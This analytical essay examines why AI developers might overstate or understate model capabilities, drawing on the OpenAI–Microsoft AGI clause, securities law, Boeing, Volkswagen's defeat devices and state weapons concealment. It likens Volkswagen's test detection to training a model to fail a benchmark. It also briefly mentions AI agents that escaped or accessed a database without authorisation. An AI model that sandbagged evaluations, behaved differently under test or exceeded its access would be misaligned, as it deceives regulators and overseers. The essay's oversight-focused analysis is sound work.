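The complaint also claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI, although it plainly couldn't do most economically valuable work better than people, as OpenAI's definition requires. Musk's lawyers supported the claim with a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had called GPT-4 an early, still incomplete version of AGI. The researchers were writing for a scientific audience, but a litigant could use their description against Microsoft's licence.

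*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. A high benchmark score alone would not have met that definition. The parties could still have disagreed about whether a system met it, because they would have had to forecast the profits it could generate.

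Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that October. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Three things still depended on the panel:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would stop when the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.
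- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

OpenAI still gained from declaring AGI early. It paid Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so once the payments stopped it would save $2 billion a year for every $10 billion of yearly revenue. As announced, the panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but not a late one, because it would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. Neither company needed protection from the other against a late declaration, since Microsoft benefited from delay and OpenAI controlled the timing.

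Microsoft also had a way to observe OpenAI's work directly. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), a report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, describes Microsoft's right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, rising later to one for every ten OpenAI staff. This would have made it hard for OpenAI to mislead Microsoft about its progress for long, even if it told the public little.

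Most of these incentives disappeared on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to an undisclosed cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from those words that the clause no longer applies, which is true of the payments. The announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods, so a declaration of AGI might still affect those rights, but billions of dollars a year in OpenAI's payments no longer depend on one.

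### Selling shares to the public

US securities law forbids a company to make untrue statements or tell half-truths about material facts when people are buying or selling its shares. The rule covers private fundraising too, but a public sale adds thousands of potential plaintiffs and a detailed registration statement, called an S-1. Buyers can sue over a false S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. OpenAI submitted a confidential S-1 in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and Anthropic filed the second amendment to its own on 10 November.

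A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A 5 per cent chance that a model's hacking ability will lead a government to ban it could well be material if the ban would cost $10 billion.

The *Basic* case was about understatement. The company had denied being in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before it announced the merger sued because they had sold too cheaply. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that denied having a breakthrough model. Silence is safer, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that the main antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, although an S-1 must still contain everything the law requires.

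Shareholders have less reason to sue over understatement than over exaggeration. If a developer plays down a model and sells shares worth $60 for $50, the buyers get a bargain and have no grounds for complaint. The existing owners lose, as does anyone else who sells at $50, so the legal risk is greatest when the company or its managers are buying shares.

AI is unusual because an ability can also be a liability. Suppose a developer hides its model's ability to hack, and the government takes the model off the market when it finds out. The developer's shares fall to $35. The buyers paid too much because the developer understated what its model could do, and they can now argue that it concealed a risk.

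A developer filing an S-1 therefore has a reason to disclose dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it might soon meet its threshold for research speed. But lawyers fill these documents with every risk they can think of to prevent lawsuits, so a warning in an S-1 is weaker evidence of what a company believes than an unprompted warning.

### When warnings become evidence

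Two days after Anthropic's amendment, four nonprofit groups used it against the company in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups rely on a California law against unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and that the groups had to divert resources from other work to deal with these threats.

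Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites Anthropic's admission in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs use these statements to argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and can't reliably control them.

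A lawyer who reads this complaint may advise a developer to say less about danger, but the complaint gives only a weak reason to do so. Several of the quotations are about ten years old, so silence now wouldn't remove them. Mark Zuckerberg's warnings were much milder than Amodei's, and the plaintiffs sued Meta anyway. The complaint also relies on incidents that no choice of words would have prevented, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. If the companies have to hand over documents in the case, a test result that contradicts a reassuring public statement could do them more harm than an old interview.

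### Which audience hears what

Market pressure gives developers a strong reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities to private investors, customers and recruits. They have a commercial reason to play down those capabilities mainly in court, and even there they gain more by making their models sound safe than by making them sound weak. A developer can try to make a model sound both capable and safe, by advertising how well it finds software flaws while describing it as little help to attackers. Contracts can give developers reason to overstate or understate capabilities, as OpenAI's did, and outsiders often can't read the terms.

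A stock market listing makes it harder for a developer to tell different audiences different things. The SEC's Regulation FD generally requires a listed company to publish any material information it gives to selected investors. An AI regulator can then compare these disclosures with the company's confidential reports, so a developer that wants a low capability rating has to accept at least some loss in its share price.

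## Companies that hid what their products could do

Companies in older industries have sometimes told one audience less than another about what their products could do, and hidden the difference for years. Some of these cases ended in court, so there are good records of what the companies gained and what they lost when they were exposed.

### Boeing's flight-control software

Boeing's 737 Max had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up in a rare type of high-speed turn. Boeing fixed this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. In June 2015, Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS could act only during that type of turn, at about 60 to 80 per cent of the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the minimum to about 20 per cent, which includes the speeds around take-off and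 landing. Boeing admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* that it told the FAA staff who judge airworthiness about the change, but not the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need.

Boeing wanted those pilots to need only a few hours of training on a computer and no simulator sessions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each Max if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so this contract alone put $200 million to nearly $400 million at stake. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

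Boeing's chief technical pilot, whose team was responsible for informing the training group, discovered MCAS's wider operating range in November 2016, when the system activated at low speed in a simulator. The pilot wrote to a colleague, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. The pilot's error had been honest up to then, but Boeing admitted that the two then kept the information from the FAA, and that the chief pilot twice asked the agency to leave MCAS out of its training report.

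The FAA published that report in July 2017. It required no simulator training and did not mention MCAS. The agency's training group learned of the wider range only after a Lion Air Max crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. A second Max crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*.

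In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The other $243.6 million was a fine, which prosecutors set equal to Boeing's estimate of what it saved by avoiding simulator training. Under the rule S − L > pF, a fine equal to the saving deters a company only if exposure is certain. If F is the whole $2.51 billion, a chance of exposure above about 10 per cent is enough to deter it. But most of that money compensated airlines and families for the crashes and the grounding. If someone had leaked the pilots' messages in 2017, before anyone died, Boeing would probably have paid far less.

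Accounts differ on how many people at Boeing were to blame. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the misconduct wasn't pervasive and that senior management hadn't facilitated it. Boeing attributed it to two former employees, Inside Defense reported. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a "culture of concealment". It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least six internal documents recorded the test. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared the result with the FAA, but acknowledged that Boeing wasn't required to.

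Knowledge of MCAS was also poorly shared within the company. The chief project engineer approved the more powerful version without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how badly the 2012 test had gone. Prosecutors charged only one employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. His defence was that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the changes, and a jury acquitted him in less than two hours, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. One juror called the affair a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", *Flying* reported.

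An AI company could make the same mistake if the team that finds a new ability in a model isn't the team that reports to the regulator. The FAA had a similar weakness, because some of its staff knew about the wider range while others relied on the old one. A regulator can reduce this risk with little effort by having its departments compare what the company has told each of them.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In May 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, according to Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024). But in 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute in exchange for Boeing paying or investing another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures (Fortune, 2025). Victims'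 families challenged the dismissal, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected their petitions (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran, so regulators got a low reading of the pollution they wanted to restrict. A developer that trained a model to fail a known benchmark would be doing much the same thing, though it would be hiding an ability rather than pollution.

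In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software could detect a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. This let Volkswagen sell diesel cars as clean without giving up performance or fuel economy, or making owners refill a tank of exhaust treatment fluid more often.

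The researchers who exposed the cheating weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University's emissions research centre, CAFEE, to test three cars. The council wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits on nitrogen oxides, according to CAFEE's slides (2019). The award was only about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

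*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports road tests of diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. The researchers drove the cars on five routes in California and took one on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres to Washington State and back.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
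|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 |
| B | 5 to 20 |
| C | at or below 1, except about 10 on hilly rural roads |

Cars A and B both comfortably passed the official test in a laboratory belonging to California's air regulator. Car A emitted about half the limit there, but roughly 30 to 70 times more on the road than in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and found none. They had also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. Car B met the limit on the road when cruising at a steady speed on flat ground.

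Thompson and colleagues didn't name the carmakers or accuse anyone, and they warned against drawing conclusions about other cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Their readings were too high for ordinary differences between laboratory and road to explain, according to MarkLines' *VW and Diesel Emission Crisis (Part 1)*.

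Volkswagen still took 16 months after the report to confess. It blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's regulator tested recalled cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. State and federal officials then threatened Volkswagen's sales by saying they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told California's regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. The employee did so against supervisors' instructions, according to the facts Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers formally admitted using a "defeat device".

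The road tests revealed a problem but couldn't prove that Volkswagen had caused it deliberately. The proof came from an insider, who spoke only after regulators had ruled out most of the company's excuses. By then Volkswagen had been selling such cars in America for about seven years. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and the worldwide cost of the scandal eventually passed €30 billion.

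### Cars with more power than advertised

American car makers in the 1960s sometimes advertised less horsepower than their engines could produce. In 1968, Ford rated its 428 Cobra Jet engine at 335 horsepower, but most later estimates are around 400. Chevrolet's L88 racing engine could produce more than 500 horsepower, but the company rated it at 430, slightly below the rating of a less powerful engine of the same size.

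Advertising a low horsepower figure helped carmakers in several ways. Insurers charged more to cover powerful cars. General Motors internally limited most of its models to one horsepower for every ten pounds of weight. Drag-racing officials classed cars by weight per advertised horsepower, so an underrated car could race against slower ones. Carmakers lost few sales by understating horsepower, because enthusiasts learned how fast the cars were from magazines and race results. In the rule's terms, S was modest but L was close to zero.

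A carmaker could understate an engine's power without inventing a figure by quoting the power it produced at a speed below its peak. This resembles publishing an AI model's score from a test with weak elicitation. Pontiac instead fitted its Firebird 400 with a small metal tab that stopped the throttle from opening fully. The lower rating was defensible for the car as sold, but an owner could get the extra power in minutes by bending the tab. A regulator concerned with what a product can do after an easy modification would have to test it with that modification made.

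Drag-racing officials didn't need the maker's cooperation to find an underrated car, because they could time it over a quarter of a mile. If an engine delivers constant power, the time needed to cover a fixed distance from a standstill depends on the cube root of weight divided by power. Racers use a rule of thumb that allows for typical losses:

time in seconds = 5.825 × (weight in pounds / horsepower)^(1/3)

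For a car that weighs 3,600 pounds with its driver and is rated at 335 horsepower, the formula predicts a time of 12.85 seconds. If the car actually takes 12.2 seconds, it must have about 392 horsepower. Because a 5 per cent shorter time implies 17 per cent more power, understatement shows up clearly, but a small timing error also changes the estimate a lot. Poor tyres or a clumsy driver can make a powerful car slow, but it is much harder to make a weak car fast, so officials could learn most from the best times.

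When a car model ran too fast for its advertised horsepower, the National Hot Rod Association assigned it a higher rating for racing, which could move it into a tougher class. The association didn't have to prove that the maker had lied. An AI regulator could similarly replace a developer's estimate of a system's capabilities with its own, without accusing anyone, if the law allowed it.

Japanese carmakers understated power together. From about 1989 to 2004, they kept to an informal agreement not to advertise more than 280 metric horsepower for cars sold in Japan, at a time of public concern about road deaths. Several of their fastest models were rated at exactly 280, but some, most famously Nissan's Skyline GT-R, produced well over 300 when owners measured them. Small differences could arise because engines vary and because owners usually measured power at the wheels and had to estimate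 what the engine produced, but a difference of 10 or 15 per cent is harder to explain.

Because the agreement limited what makers advertised, they could keep building faster cars and advertise the same figure. They seem to have faced no penalty when this became common knowledge. The proposed cap on perplexity could fail in the same way if developers measured their own models and nobody checked the results.

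### Bell Laboratories' magnetic recorder

In the early 1930s, Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, developed a way to record speech on magnetic steel tape. By 1934, he had built a working answering machine, but AT&T chose not to sell it.

The historian Mark Clark, who reconstructed AT&T's decision from company records in a 1993 account, found that managers feared people would use the telephone less if someone could record their calls. Business people might worry that a recording would turn up in a contract dispute, and others might avoid discussing anything they wouldn't put in writing. AT&T also had little to lose by waiting, because it restricted what equipment customers could connect to its network and so had no serious competitor in answering machines.

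The technology wasn't entirely secret, since Hickman described the laboratory's work on magnetic tape in the company's technical journal in 1937. AT&T mainly withheld the product and its reasons for not selling it. Customers had no obvious right to either, so this is a case of withholding but not clearly one of understatement.

German companies introduced a commercial tape recorder, the Magnetophon, in 1935, and after the Second World War American companies built their own tape industry largely by studying German machines. The success of those machines showed that tape recording worked, but nobody could tell from it that Bell Laboratories had built an answering machine years earlier. A rival's breakthrough can therefore make a secret commercially worthless without exposing it.

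### What exposed them

| Case | Time hidden | What exposed it | Direct cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 2 years | a fatal crash | $2.51bn, then another $1.1bn |
| Volkswagen | about 7 years | road tests, then an employee | more than €30bn |
| American horsepower | often months | race times and magazine tests | a tougher racing class |
| Japanese horsepower | up to 15 years, often as an open secret | owners' measurements | apparently none |
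| Bell Laboratories | almost 60 years | a historian in the company's archive | no penalty, but a lost lead in tape recording |

In every case except AT&T's, someone saw the product working under real conditions, and the maker didn't control the evidence. Researchers drove Volkswagen's cars and officials timed Ford's, and neither company could stop them. AT&T's answering machine stayed inside Bell Laboratories, so outsiders had nothing to test, and it remained secret for decades.

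Information from inside the companies explained what outside measurements couldn't. Hickman's work survived in company records, an employee told regulators about Volkswagen's software, and Boeing's internal messages showed what its pilots had known. But insiders rarely came forward first. The FAA relied on some Boeing employees to check the company's work on its behalf, and at least four of them knew about the alarming 2012 simulator test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

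The consequences of exposure depended much more on who was harmed than on how long or how blatantly the company had hidden the truth. Japanese carmakers misled the public about engine power for 15 years with few consequences, whereas Boeing hid one software change for two years and paid billions after people died. A developer that thinks an accident is unlikely may therefore expect F to be small, even if it knows F would be enormous after a disaster.

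### The cases nobody found

These cases can't show how often concealment works, because a company that hides something successfully leaves no public record of it. Suppose 100 companies hide a product's abilities. Fifty are careless and have an 80 per cent chance of exposure, while the other 50 are careful and have a 10 per cent chance. On average, 40 careless companies and 5 careful ones would be exposed, and the other 55 would not. Someone who studied only the 45 exposed companies would find that almost nine in ten were careless, and might wrongly conclude that companies that hide things usually get caught.

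We can't estimate p, the chance of exposure, from a list of scandals, because every company on it was caught. The list also omits companies that could have hidden something and chose not to, so it can't show how common concealment is either.

Chance played a large part in some of these exposures. If the 737 Max had used two sensors from the start, MCAS might never have caused a crash, and the FAA's training group might still not know that Boeing had misled it. The West Virginia researchers happened to test two Volkswagens while looking for evidence that diesel could be clean. Clark could tell Hickman's story only because AT&T had kept the records for 60 years.

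After one company is exposed, researchers can sometimes estimate how much concealment went undetected by testing the whole industry. The ICCT, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, later analysed tests of European diesel cars made before road testing became part of the official procedure in 2017. In about 1,400 tests run by government authorities under controlled conditions, 77 to 85 per cent of the readings were above a threshold that the ICCT considers suspicious, depending on the age of the emissions standard. The ICCT thinks this indicates the likely use of prohibited defeat devices. A suspicious reading doesn't prove intent, and the figures are for tests rather than companies, but they suggest that the problem went well beyond Volkswagen.

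AI regulators could do the same. If they caught one developer weakening its models for a test, they could rerun that test on every other developer's models under conditions the developers hadn't seen in advance.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

A car's power and emissions are much easier to define than an AI model's capabilities. Horsepower is a single quantity with an agreed unit, and it doesn't depend on the driver's skill. An AI model has thousands of abilities, and its score on each depends on how testers elicit it. If outsiders get a much higher score than the developer published, the developer may have hidden the ability, or the outsiders may have found a technique the developer didn't know. Volkswagen couldn't offer a similar explanation for the difference between its cars' lab and road emissions, because its own software caused it.

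Outsiders also have less access to AI models than to cars. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and take it to an independent laboratory, and it would still contain the software Volkswagen installed. Most frontier models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer could change a model between tests or give an inspector a different version from the one customers use. Outsiders can't test an internal model at all, which makes it more like Hickman's answering machine.

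Other differences make concealment harder in AI. Once a developer releases a model, millions of people can try it at little cost, while the West Virginia team had only three cars to test. AI companies also compete intensely and their researchers often change jobs, so a secret like AT&T's would be unlikely to last 60 years. But a much shorter concealment might still matter, because two years in AI would cover several generations of models, whereas Boeing's two years covered a small part of an airliner's working life.

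## States that hid military capability

A state that hides a weapon makes much the same calculation as a company that plays down a product. Secrecy can keep rivals from preparing against the weapon, but a weapon they don't know about can't deter them. Since no court or regulator can force a hostile state to open its records, rival states use spies, satellites and inspectors to find out what it has.

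### Which secrets are worth keeping

Most weapons still work after the enemy has heard of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls the exceptions clandestine capabilities. For example, a state that can disable an enemy's missiles through a software flaw loses that capability once the enemy learns of the flaw and fixes it.

Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes gains by revealing a clandestine military capability. Scholars had mostly assumed that states keep such capabilities secret. In International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Austin Long says the decision to reveal one depends on whether the state has another way to do the same thing and how easily the rival can fix the weakness that the capability exploits.

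| | Rival can fix the weakness easily | Rival would fix it slowly |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Hide it, as the United States allegedly did with a 1980s programme to disrupt Soviet command systems | Depends on the case |
| State has substitutes | Depends on the case | Show it, as the United States did in 1983 by releasing intercepted Soviet air defence messages after the shooting down of a Korean airliner |

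A state's reasons for hiding a capability can change over time. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it had few other ways to get warning of a major war and expected the Soviet Union to find countermeasures if it found out. A spy ring in the US Navy gave the secret away, and the Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay close to home under protection. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered much of its tracking ability and believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines. Its admirals then discussed this ability openly in Congress, hoping to persuade Soviet leaders that competing was hopeless.

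A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft, by letting Soviet intelligence learn that the technology was real while feeding it false technical details. Holmes (2020), reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, writes that a navy can similarly reveal a missile's range without revealing its design. Holmes adds that secrecy also has a military drawback, because forces can't practise realistically with a weapon they have to hide. An AI developer that lets only a few employees use a model may likewise never learn everything the model can do.

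By this reasoning, a developer whose model finds software flaws has good reason to hide the flaws, since each becomes useless to an attacker once someone fixes it. The developer has much less reason to hide the model's general ability to find them, because defenders can't fix flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic made this distinction with Mythos Preview when it announced the model's ability but withheld details of unpatched flaws.

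### Feigning weakness

A state may also want its enemy to underestimate its strength as a whole. In late November 1950, American commanders in Korea estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops faced over 440,000 under UN command. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea over mountain roads. They hid by day, and any unit that had to march in daylight stood still whenever an aircraft appeared. The UN offensive that began on 24 November collapsed when the Chinese attacked.

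China's decision to hide its army is puzzling if it mainly wanted to keep American forces away from its border, because showing the army might have done that without a war. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) explains the decision with a model in which one state makes a demand and its opponent either accepts or fights. A strong state wants the opponent to know its strength while they bargain, but to underestimate it if they fight.

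Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the state is strong. A strong state wins 90 per cent of the time if the opponent hasn't mobilised extra forces and 70 per cent if it has. For a weak state, the figures are 20 and 15 per cent. Fighting costs each side 5 per cent of what is at stake, and mobilising costs the opponent another 8 per cent. If q is the opponent's estimate of the chance that it faces a strong state, mobilising just pays for itself when

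0.20q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.08

which gives q = 20 per cent. If strong states always made large demands, the opponent would take a modest demand as a sign of weakness and wouldn't mobilise. A strong state could then make a modest demand and, if the opponent refused it, fight an unprepared enemy. In equilibrium, strong states do this 75 per cent of the time. Out of 100 states, about 19 strong ones and all 75 weak ones make the modest demand, so a fifth of modest demands come from strong states, just few enough that the opponent doesn't mobilise.

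Strong states pretend to be weak less often when surprise is worth more to them, because the opponent then has more to lose from being unprepared and mobilises on weaker suspicion.

Feigned weakness may also lead a rival to build the wrong weapon. Papers Past's *Germans Hoaxed*, a 1939 newspaper article, reports the German naval historian Hans Hallmann's claim that the British Admiralty gave the press false information about three cruisers ordered in 1905. He said this led German officials to expect eight 9.2-inch guns on each ship. The ships had eight 12-inch guns, and Germany's response to them was far weaker. Hallmann was a semi-official historian, though, and may have preferred to blame British trickery rather than German misjudgement.

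AI developers can also gain from surprise, but for a shorter time, because rivals can test a product as soon as it goes on sale. The main lesson of Slantchev's model for AI is that where strong developers gain by looking weak, a developer's modest claims are poor evidence that its capabilities are limited.

### Why states refuse inspection

Two rival states could often both save money by agreeing not to build a weapon and letting inspectors check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom make such agreements because inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

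In their model, one state could arm in secret, and the other would respond with an arms race or a war if it found out. An agreement saves both sides these costs. If future years count as much as the present, the state that could arm will keep its word when

[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ sG − c

Here c is the cost of a secret programme over some period, s is the chance that it succeeds in that time, and G is the value of success. R is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, and d is the chance that inspectors notice a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. The cheating state loses the reward if inspectors catch it or if the programme succeeds, because the state then reveals the weapon to gain leverage.

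Suppose c is 4, s is 20 per cent, G is 100 and R is 40. The right side is 16 and the left side is 8 + 32d, so inspectors need at least a 25 per cent chance of noticing. For a more powerful weapon, with G at 200, they need about an 88 per cent chance. But suppose any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of noticing would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The states can then ban the less powerful weapon but not the more powerful one, even though both states would gain from either ban.

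Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements only where states can check each other's compliance from outside, or where inspectors would learn little beyond what they need to verify compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but reached a similar agreement in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks once they could count missile silos by satellite.

Satellites couldn't keep track of medium-range missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections on its own territory. For the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union, American officials devised a more limited check at a missile factory. A sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there.

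### Warships heavier than declared

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the size of warships but included no inspections, because shipyards usually built large ships in the open over several years. In 1932, the British Admiralty thought it could check the number of ships and the size of their guns without inspectors. It accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but expected them to notice large ones.

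Germany took advantage of this margin. In November 1945, prosecutors at Nuremberg read out a German navy document comparing ships' true weights with the figures given to Britain. The transcript, which the online archive PHDN (1945) reproduces, includes these figures:

| Ship | Tons notified | Actual tons |
|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst | 26,000 | 31,300 |
| Ship "F", later the Bismarck | 35,000 | 41,700 |
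| A larger planned ship | 46,850 | 56,200 |

All three ships were about 20 per cent over their declared weight. Five ships like the Bismarck would together have carried 33,500 undeclared tons, almost the declared weight of a sixth ship. Spies would probably have noticed a sixth battleship, but the same weight spread over five was much harder to see. Similarly, an AI developer's slight understatements of several results could add up to a large one.

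Other navies also understated the weight of their warships. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons and built them considerably heavier. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* lists the ship at 11,683 tons, above the treaty limit of 10,000. In August 1936, an explosion on board forced the Gorizia into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs, according to Destinations Journey's *Italian Heavy Cruiser Gorizia*. British officials who examined it there concluded it was over the limit, but Britain made no formal complaint.

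Governments may have reasons to let a violation pass. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation critical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect negotiations. The rule S − L > pF assumes that exposure leads to a penalty, F. If the victim would rather stay quiet, F can be close to zero however good the detection is.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

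Biological weapons are far easier to hide than battleships. The 1972 convention that banned them did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. Part of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also made ordinary medical products.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody could investigate freely at the site. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for another decade.

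Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the organisation's work. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and provided much more detail. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year. The accident had left physical evidence, but outsiders needed insiders' accounts, and later access to the city, to choose confidently between the two explanations.

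### North Korea's plutonium declaration

North Korea gave inspectors something they could test. Reactors produce plutonium inside their fuel, and a state has to separate it chemically before using it in a bomb. The steps below draw on two sources. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) is the official account from the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) is a more technical reconstruction.

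1. **Declaration.** On 4 May 1992, North Korea submitted an inventory of its nuclear material. Officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. They said it came from a few damaged fuel rods.
2. **Sampling.** Inspectors collected samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handled freshly purified plutonium.
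3. **Dating.** Laboratories measured how much of one form of plutonium had decayed into americium. The results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.
4. **Matching.** Plutonium left in the waste should have had the same mix of isotopes, or atomic forms, as the purified product. It didn't, which implied that North Korea had processed other fuel as well.
5. **Recalculating.** The isotopes also showed that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed. Such fuel contains more plutonium.

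The dating works because purification removes the americium, which resets the clock. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so after t years the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is roughly

2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after plutonium is purified, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. A technician who falsifies a logbook can't easily change this ratio to match in every trace of dust inside a glove box.

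Inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, about two months after the declaration. North Korea replied that waste from a small 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought the reply might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the ones in the glove boxes.

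The samples couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. North Korea had hidden a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, but possibly several kilograms if it came from the main reactor. Waste from the process might have settled the question, and American satellite photographs suggested where to look. One apparent waste site had been covered with earth and landscaped. At another, earth had been piled around the lower floor of a two-storey building so that it looked like a one-storey building. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992 and seen no sign of a basement.

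North Korea said both places were military sites with no nuclear role and refused to let inspectors take samples there. On 12 March 1993, it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A week later, the IAEA offered to discuss how to protect military secrets during an inspection, but North Korea still refused access. On 1 April, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but in 1994 it emptied the reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods from known positions. Those rods would have helped them reconstruct the reactor's history. In 1998, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that North Korea was still keeping inspectors from monitoring its liquid waste tanks.

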